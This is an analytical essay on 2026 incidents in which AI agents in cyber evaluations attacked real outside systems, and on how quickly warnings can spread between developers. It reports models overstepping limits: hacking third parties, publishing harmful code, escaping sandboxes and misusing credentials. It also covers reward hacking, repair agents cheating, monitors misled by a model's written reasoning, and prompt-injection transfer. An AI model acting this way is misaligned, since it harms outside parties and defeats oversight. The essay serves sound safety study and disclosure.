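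Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. The model had clearly labelled about 1% that way in the original run. So it could recognise the evidence, but hardly ever did while pursuing the task.

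Recognizing that the systems might be real did little to restrain Mythos 5. At one point in the replays, stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to write that they might be, from about 11% of cases to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

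Reminders lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last message it had received restated the limits of the task, but in only 40% when that message had come three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own previous actions pushed it to continue, and observed the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. This matters to any developer who relies on a warning at the start of a task, because the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

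The internal model's decision to stop was unusual. Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the point where the model had recognised a real company, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. Its chance of stopping in a longer run depends on whether successive decisions are independent, which Anthropic does not know. If they are, a 5.5% chance in every ten actions gives about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). If they are strongly correlated, a model that fails to stop at first may never do so.

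The same doubt applies to Gemini. A model that stops in a single run might stop nearly every time or only rarely. Replaying the Gemini runs could show which is the case.

In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise once it could no longer reach its target, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic also replayed the internal model's run with a working option to end the task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. Other developers can easily add a way to quit, even without knowing why the models behaved as they did.

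### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic took about six weeks to reach its current diagnosis. On July 30 it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On August 31 it described them as an operational security failure together with two alignment problems. The September assessment treats the models' conduct as misalignment but still names the open connection as the proximate cause.

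It calls the two problems "biased reasoning", where a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", where a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide its actions. The models were misaligned in the sense that they used unintended means, as A's model did with the administrator's password.

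The models had written repeatedly that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic's first diagnosis went wrong because it took this as what they believed. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and that it had wanted to disclose quickly. Its measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that Mythos 5 may have been less certain of this than its writing implied, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive.

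The advantages of publishing quickly probably outweighed the error in the July report. Anthropic published six days after it found the incidents. If it had waited for the September diagnosis, other developers would have learned of the open connection about six weeks later. But anyone who relied on the July report had good reason to check their test networks and little reason to check their training. Disclosing in stages, with corrections, seems the best way to handle this problem, provided that other developers read the corrections as carefully as the first report.

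Anthropic searched its training for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it did find that it had made a mistake with Mythos 5. During development it had trained two versions, one of which included early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because it was more pleasant to use and because the company feared that the exercises made models lazy. In a later experiment, further training from a common starting point with a broader set of such exercises reduced biased reasoning to an average score of about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

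This part of the diagnosis is the most likely to help other developers, because they all have to choose between a persistent model and one that gives up readily. If customers generally prefer persistence, several companies may have independently made the same compromise and given their models the same latent flaw, even without sharing suppliers or data.

Milder signs had appeared earlier. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had rationalised taking part in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for other users' credentials. Anthropic had described both in the documents it publishes with new models, and it now regards the 2026 incidents as more severe instances of the same problems. Its pre-release testing had not revealed how severe the problems could be, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with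 signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

So far, most of this diagnosis rests on Anthropic's examination of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. It has since published other work on Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one section of the company's August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 5 report covers the use of AI in Anthropic's own research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR had apparently not published its findings on the incidents by then.

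### What the warning changed

The alert first led developers and testers to review their old records. After finding the January incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

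Using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct is risky because a model that has misled itself can also mislead the model monitoring it. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also a Claude model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The large search was less exposed to this risk because its first stage looked for traces of internet access, which do not depend on how a model explains itself.

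METR also scanned its own evaluations and reported on August 31 that the initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). A fair count of shared flaws needs to include negative results like this one.

Testing stopped for a time and resumed under stricter rules. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and paused its internal ones for a shorter period. It also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. If a model tries to leave its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, Anthropic's software now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers of models with reduced safeguards must confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the exercise has a solution, and monitor the run live. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet")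 rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), since a description may be false. OpenAI committed to reviewing its own arrangements with outside testers and to bringing laboratories, evaluators and national institutes together to agree on common practices.

Anthropic also based new tests on the summer's failures, including those of other developers. One test, which drew on the Irregular and UK institute cases, was a capture-the-flag exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits. Another consisted of ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

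| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempted escape in the sandbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, its newest models at the time, did much better than Mythos 5. However, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the capture-the-flag hacking test, which suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually bad more than it suggests steady progress. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in ordinary programming tasks but took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. Two tests of what looks like the same flaw can therefore give quite different impressions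 of whether a fix has worked.

The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates, because an automated examiner actively tried to provoke bad behaviour in these tests, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in normal use. In every run that involved serious harm, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic can't rule out that the same models would behave better with real people and systems.

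A third test recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, using details OpenAI had published. None of the eight Claude models in the table carried out the attack. Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises, in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. This variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

This experiment comes closer than anything else that followed the July alarm to what B is supposed to do in the invented case. One developer checked whether its own models would fail in the way another had reported, and identified a training fault that could produce the behaviour. The result gives every developer a specific fault to look for, but it does not show that similar exercises caused the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and a simplified test could miss the flaw in the production models.

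Later models have improved further on some measures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a November test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.1 had scored 0% in the earlier sandbox test, which is another reason not to rely on a single test. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the document accompanying Mythos 5.2 also has a section on whether the model will publish harmful content to public software registries, as Mythos 5 did.

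It is hard to tell how much of this improvement would carry over to real situations. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. A model may behave well because it suspects a test. But in the 2026 incidents, the danger came from models that mistook real situations for tests and behaved worse, so it isn't obvious whether suspicion makes the test results better or worse.

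### Google's silence, and the failures that followed

Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google learned of this from Irregular in late July but did not make it public until it confirmed the intrusions on September 18, about seven weeks later. In the meantime, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported their own cases from Irregular's tests.

Google's silence did less damage than it would have done in May. By early August other developers had already named the misconfiguration and Irregular had responded to it, so a report from Google would not have changed how anyone repaired a test environment. It could have helped explain the models' conduct. Throughout August, Anthropic was trying to establish why its models had kept attacking systems that looked real. Gemini, a separately trained model, had been in the same supplier's environment and, by Google's account, had stopped. A detailed record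 of that run might have shown why Gemini behaved differently, or whether it had just been lucky, as the internal Anthropic model probably was.

Irregular knew about the cases at all four developers before the public did. The Next Web points out that Irregular is a private company with no duty to disclose to those it harmed. It warned its customers within days, which mattered most for the repair, but each customer decided whether outsiders learned anything.

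The warning also failed to prevent further incidents. The UK institute's evaluation began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement and one day after Anthropic had found its own three cases. Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations by then but had not yet published anything. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour, so better monitoring limited the damage. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged Mythos 5's behaviour there to be severe. The lead time was under two weeks, counted from the attack on Hugging Face. That was too short for a diagnosis, but perhaps long enough to postpone an evaluation that combined internet access with disabled safeguards.

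OpenAI's own review kept finding less serious cases after July 21. A week later, the company reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other evaluations. In September, according to The Next Web, researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. These discoveries concern old failures and do not show that the repairs had failed.

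In a new incident on September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported the incident that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. In July it had promised stronger protections around training as well as evaluations, so it had already recognised the danger but had not yet removed it.

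## When does a warning arrive in time?

A developer that knows about a danger can run out of time to remove it, as OpenAI's September incident suggests. For a warning to help, lead time must exceed response time, which has four parts:

response time = noticing + disclosure + diagnosis + repair.

In the invented case, suppose A takes two weeks to learn that its model erased the sales records, one week to tell B and C, and four weeks to trace the behaviour to its training. B then needs four weeks to retrain its own model, for a total of 11 weeks. B's model would fail about 13 weeks after A's, so B finishes with two weeks to spare. B can also start testing its model while A is still looking for the cause. Without such overlap, a three-week delay in any step would make B late.

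Noticing the problem was the slowest step in several of the 2026 cases. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents it reported in July. Without OpenAI's alarm, Anthropic might never have noticed them.

People can also see signs of a failure without recognising what they mean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental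 attack*, it made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Disclosure then took a day.

### A simple model of lead time

A hypothetical example shows how the number of developers and the frequency of failure affect the time available. Suppose n models have the same flaw, and each fails at random, independently of the others, an average of f times a year. Together they fail an average of nf times a year, so the first failure comes after 1/(nf) years on average.

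The other n − 1 models then have to get through the response time R without failing. Each has a chance of exp(−fR) of doing so, where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Multiplying the chances for all n − 1 models gives

P(no other model fails in time R) = exp(−(n − 1)fR).

If five models each fail once every five years on average (f = 0.2) and the response takes three months (R = 0.25), the first failure comes after a year on average. The chance that none of the other four models fails before the repair is exp(−4 × 0.2 × 0.25) = exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. The table varies one of these inputs at a time.

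| Models with the flaw (n) | Failures per model per year (f) | Average wait for the first failure | Chance that no other model fails within three months | Average number of other models that fail within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 year | 0.82 | 0.2 of 4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 6 months | 0.64 | 0.4 of 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 weeks | 0.14 | 1.6 of 4 |

Doubling the number of developers halves the wait for the first failure, so the warning comes earlier. But it also leaves less time to use the warning, because more models could fail before the repair is ready.

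The last column shows that a late warning can still be useful. When each model fails twice a year, a second failure within three months is very likely, but on average more than two of the other four models are repaired in time. A test that requires no other model to fail would count this warning as too late. That test is right if a second failure would be a catastrophe, but too strict if each failure means that one customer loses a week of sales records.

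By the same formula, a 90% chance that no other model fails requires a response time under 48 days in the first row of the table, 21 days in the second and 5 days in the third.

The failure rate f depends on both the flaw and how much people use the model. In Anthropic's first review of its cyber tests, about one run in 23,500 ended in an intrusion. At that rate, f would be 0.2 for a developer that made 4,700 such runs a year and 2 for one that made 47,000. A tenfold increase in use could therefore cut the deadline from 48 days to 5 without any change in the models.

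### When most failures go unnoticed

In the model so far, someone notices the first failure at once. Suppose instead that people notice only one failure in four, that unnoticed failures change nothing, and that failures keep recurring. On average, the first failure anyone notices is then the fourth. With five AI models and an f of 0.2, it comes after an average of four years, three years after the first failure.

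If the three months now cover only disclosure, diagnosis and repair, the chance that no other model fails before the repair drops from 0.82 to about 0.24. The 0.24 includes cases in which the first model fails again and someone notices before any other model has failed. In this example, better monitoring helps much more than faster repair. Halving the three months would raise the chance only to about 0.27, while noticing half of all failures would raise it to about 0.45.

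In 2026, too, several failures went unnoticed before one caused alarm. Searching old records, as Anthropic did in July, can find such failures later, but it shortens the delay in noticing them only if developers search routinely or something prompts them to.

### Why models fail at different times

Real models do not fail at a constant rate. A model can fail at a customer's office only between its release and its withdrawal, so release dates produce some of the staggering. If A releases its model in January, B plans to release in May, and A's model fails in March, B has two months to repair its own before any customer uses it. This is probably the easiest kind of lead time to use, because B knows its release date in advance and can postpone it.

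Differences in how customers use the models also make a timely warning slightly more likely. If most of A's customers let its model administer their computers while most of B's use theirs to draft letters, A's model encounters blocked deletions far more often and will probably fail first. Suppose one of the five models fails 0.6 times a year and the other four 0.1 times each, for the same total as before. The first failure still comes after a year on average, but the chance that no other model fails within three months rises from 0.82 to 0.86, because the model that fails most often will probably fail first, leaving only models that fail less often. The advantage disappears if B's customers start using its model the way A's do.

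Safeguards around a model can also delay a failure. Anthropic studied three cyber incidents in depth, all from tests where such safeguards were off, and found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Tests without safeguards can therefore expose a flaw before customers encounter it, as long as the tests themselves are safe. But a developer with strong filters may take the lack of visible failures as evidence that its model has no flaw. The flaw would then appear when someone bypassed the filters or turned them off for a legitimate purpose.

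Limited capability can also delay a failure. A's model can misuse an administrator's password only if it can find the file, recognise the password and log in with it. A weaker model with the same training fault would get stuck at the first step and appear well behaved. If a flaw shows as soon as a model reaches a certain capability, the lead time is how long the next developer takes to reach it.

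All of this assumes that the models don't share a trigger for failure. A shared trigger would make their failures dependent and could reduce lead time to almost nothing.

### Capability gaps between developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led it, for a median of about seven weeks.

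Seven weeks is a poor estimate of the gap between developers. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but some of the new leaders came from the company that already had the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together held first place for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, however small, so some of the changes may reflect only measurement error. Time at the top ends when anyone overtakes the leader, so it doesn't measure how far behind the other developers are.

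Epoch AI's scores and release dates allow a more direct comparison. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 with a score of 153.4. The table shows when three other developers first released a model that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Model | Score | Release date | Days after Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | November 18, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
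| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | February 5, 2026 | 79 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | April 8, 2026 | 141 |

If a flaw had appeared in each of these models on its release day and developers needed six weeks to respond, Google's failure would have come too late to help OpenAI but early enough to help Anthropic and Meta. If they needed three months, only Meta would have benefited. These gaps are uncertain because Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from about 151 to 160. They also depend on the threshold chosen. For example, Anthropic took 84 days to match the score that OpenAI reached with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

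Larger gaps separate some groups of developers. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The open models were four months behind on average, up from three months in an earlier analysis that ended in October 2025. This estimate treats an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, the average lag is six months. The open models scored 8 points lower on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI reports for the top score since September 2024, about 14 points a year. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

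Developers of open-weight models therefore seem to have the most time to learn from failures at the frontier. They also have the most reason to use that time before release, since a later fix does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

A general index can be misleading about a particular flaw. A developer that is four months behind overall may be level with the leaders in hacking, and a hacking failure would depend on that ability alone. Release dates are also an imperfect measure of the gap, because developers use and test their models before releasing them. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased research prototype, and Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. The true gap could be longer or shorter than the gap between public releases, depending on how long each company holds its models back.

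A capability gap also gives warning only if the leading model fails before the next developer catches up. Suppose a flaw becomes possible at a certain capability and from then on causes an average of two failures a year. If the next developer is 79 days behind, the chance that the leader's model fails in that time is 1 − exp(−2 × 79/365), or about 35%. At an average of 0.2 failures a year, the chance is about 4%. If a flaw rarely causes failures, the leader may have reached the dangerous capability long before anyone knows it, and by then several other developers will have reached it too.

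### How long a real response took

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and Anthropic published an account of its own changes 41 days later, on August 31. That interval is about a week shorter than the median of seven weeks at the top of the index, but the comparison is too loose to show that a warning arrives in time.

The 41 days run from disclosure to a blog post, so they leave out the time OpenAI took to notice the attack and the months in which earlier failures went unnoticed at Anthropic. They also end when only some repairs were complete. By August 31, Anthropic had resumed its cyber evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning, but it had not finished its diagnosis. Some high-risk training environments were still paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until the software that detects escapes was improved. The 41-day figure therefore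 probably overestimates the time from warning to repair for the test environments, but it underestimates the time needed to repair the models' behaviour.

A pause can protect other people long before a repair is ready. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In the simple model with five models and an f of 2, the chance that no other model fails is about 0.41 over 41 days but 0.96 over two days. If every developer paused within two days, most of the risk during the longer repair would disappear. Pausing works well for tests, which a developer can halt on its own. Halting a model that thousands of firms rely on is much more disruptive, so B might wait until the diagnosis was clear.

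Two earlier episodes at Anthropic give some idea of how much repairs to training can vary. In February 2026 the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments where the model had learned this habit, and resumed from an earlier version.

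But by spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Some faults still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

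The February repair took little effort because Anthropic caught the problem within days and knew which stretch of training to undo. B would rarely have those advantages with a flaw it learned about from A, since its model might have finished training months earlier.

### Repairing a well-described flaw

AI systems may soon shorten this part of the response. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could devise training methods that reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour. These included deception, reward hacking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

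Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read one another's results before they tried again.

The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had closed:

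closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the distance to 1.0. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to get any credit. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

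For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

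A second experiment came closer to B's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 guided its search with the same kind of simulated audit that Chen and colleagues used for the final score, so the result may somewhat overstate the improvement.

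If these results carry over to real incidents, developers could find a candidate repair within days once they have a good set of tests, but they would still have to check it and install it in their products. In the simple model, the benefit would be moderate. Suppose the three months of response time consist of two months for noticing, disclosure and diagnosis, and one month for repair. Removing the repair month entirely would raise the chance that no other model fails from 0.82 to 0.88 when f is 0.2, and from 0.14 to 0.26 when f is 2.

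A new failure also doesn't come with a set of tests. The agents had several benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour, and when Chen and colleagues gave them only one, the improvement did not generalise. If B trained its model to pass a single test based on A's lost sales records, the model could learn to leave such records alone and still misuse passwords elsewhere. As future work, Chen and colleagues suggest developing software that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test, which would shorten the time between disclosure and repair.

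Some failures would be slow to repair even with a suitable test, because they appear only after hours or days of work. The longest run in Anthropic's incidents lasted 34 hours, and a single run of that length would take up most of an automated researcher's two days. The study also does not show whether the improvements would last through a long period of further training on other tasks. Better scores do not rule out that a model has learned to conceal the behaviour.

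Another weakness of automated repair is that the agent making the repair may itself be flawed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has built a mathematical model of what could happen if AI systems did much of the work of building and checking their successors. The model divides that work into a cooperative part, which helps people oversee later systems, and an uncooperative part, which makes oversight harder. Cooperative work accidentally produces some uncooperative systems, and monitoring and repair remove some of them. Response time, which is fixed in the simple model above, can therefore change. It gets shorter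 if cooperative systems improve the monitoring, and longer if new ways of failing accumulate faster than anyone can cover them.

Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% of the work. Detection and repair would have to be three to six times more effective to bring the share just below 10%, the level the group treats as high risk. These figures are speculative, especially because the model assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today.

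The model also suggests that people can learn only so much from the failures they see. Visible misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but uncooperative systems weaken the monitoring, so what people see understates the problem. For every path on which the share of uncooperative systems stays low, EleutherAI found one that looks almost the same but ends badly. A developer that saw few failures would need to know how well its monitoring worked before being reassured.

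## What could make separate models fail at the same moment?

The estimates of lead time so far leave out shared triggers, which could make A's and B's models fail at the same moment.

*A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (Marshall and Olkin, 1966), a report for Boeing's research laboratories, describes three ways for two parts of a machine to fail at the same instant. The same shock may hit both, both may lose an input they depend on, or one may destroy the other, as when a jet engine explodes and wrecks the one next to it. All three have counterparts in AI models. For these models, the shared shock can be either a harmful input or an event in the outside world, so there are four kinds of trigger.

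### Harmful inputs that spread

AI agents read web pages, emails and files as they work. Someone can hide instructions in this material, and the model may follow them instead of the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the models of A, B and C all read the same page, one hidden instruction could make all three fail.

Separate models can fail at the same moment only if an input that makes one fail also makes others fail. In 2023 researchers found that some prompts built to defeat one model's safeguards also defeated those of models from other companies. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that machine-optimised attack text mostly fails against models from other developers. Text optimised against a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded in 61% of trials on that model, 25% on a larger Qwen model and 2% on Google's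 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Attacks that people write seem to transfer better between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models, and many worked again, especially on models from the same developer. They concluded that there was "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems".

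*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 leading models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had defeated Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5.

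B should therefore pay most attention to attacks on models that are harder to defeat than its own. An attack that gets through A's strong defences will probably get through B's too, but B may learn very little from one that works on a weak model.

The competition probably overstates how well attacks carry over between models, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The results also show that one input can affect many models, but not that it would reach them at the same time. A hidden instruction on a web page would cause failures over days or weeks, as different models happened to read it, while a mass email could reach most of them within an hour.

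Developers may be able to block a harmful text with a filter long before they could retrain a model, but someone has to notice the text first. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's reply gave the user no sign of the attack. An input like that could affect many models before anyone reported it.

### A component that changes for everyone

The best-documented example of this kind of trigger comes from ordinary security software. CrowdStrike sells a program that monitors business computers for signs of attack, and the company frequently sends it small updates describing new threats. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed millions of computers.

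CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the program since February. A new type of update was designed to use 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because CrowdStrike's test cases and first several updates accepted any value for the 21st input. The July update required a specific value, so the program tried to read an entry that did not exist, and the computer crashed.

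Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, all of which were online at some point between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, this was less than 1% of Windows machines, but the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines, among others. The flaw lay dormant for five months, then caused millions of machines to fail within 78 minutes. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number were back online.

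Those computers all ran the same program, so the case does not show that different AI models would fail together. But different models can rely on the same outside service. One such service, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of the world's websites, failed on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a configuration file. Willison (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, who said that the file then went to every machine in the network and caused the software to fail because it exceeded a size limit. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) put the outage at about five and a half hours.

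Rival models became unavailable at the same time, but they did not misbehave. A failure would be more dangerous in a shared component that restrains the models. Suppose A, B and C all use the same outside service to decide which actions need a person's approval, and a faulty update makes it let every action through without approval. All three models would lose this protection within minutes, and customers might notice nothing wrong.

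Whether models fail at the same moment depends more on a change in a component they share than on the sharing itself. The misconfigured test environment of 2026 was also a shared component, but its connection had been open all along, so the models failed months apart.

### Outside events and dates

A market crash or a sudden change in the law can put every model in a situation its training data did not cover. If the models then make the same mistake, they fail together even if they share no service and never exchange a message.

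*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies AI agents in financial markets, where economists call this common exposure. The agents' errors can also compound, because each agent changes the conditions that the others respond to. If trading agents all sell when prices fall, their sales push prices down further and cause more selling. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), agents trained on overlapping data may arrive at the same strategy without any agreement between the firms that use them.

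Some events that worry insurers are not triggers in this sense. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a court ruling that increases the liability of many AI companies at once. The ruling would make failures more expensive but would not cause any. The paper also points out that a new model can change the risks for everyone just by being more capable. For example, attackers could use it to find weaknesses in several older models within a short time.

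A date can trigger the most closely timed failures, because all models that mishandle February 29 will do so on the same day. But developers know the date in advance and can test for the problem by changing the clock on a test machine. They cannot test as precisely for an unexpected event, but the resulting failures may be hours or days apart, depending on when users bring each model a task affected by the event. The case for this kind of trigger is weaker than the case for shared inputs and components because it rests largely on comparison with finance.

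### One model's output as another's input

In a cascade, one system's failure makes others more likely to fail. For example, after A's model erases the week of sales records, B's model, which orders stock for the same firm, might read the empty file as a week without sales and cancel the next delivery. This could happen even if B had trained its model never to use a stray password, so the two models don't need to share a flaw.

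In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how errors build up as text passes through a series of models. They took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and used each new version to answer the questions. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, although nobody had tried to mislead the model.

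Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which a single harmful image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents through their normal exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, it would reach a million in 20 steps (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million), or 20 minutes at one minute per step.

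The access token in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation is a small real example. It gave OpenAI's model an opportunity it would not have had without Anthropic's model.

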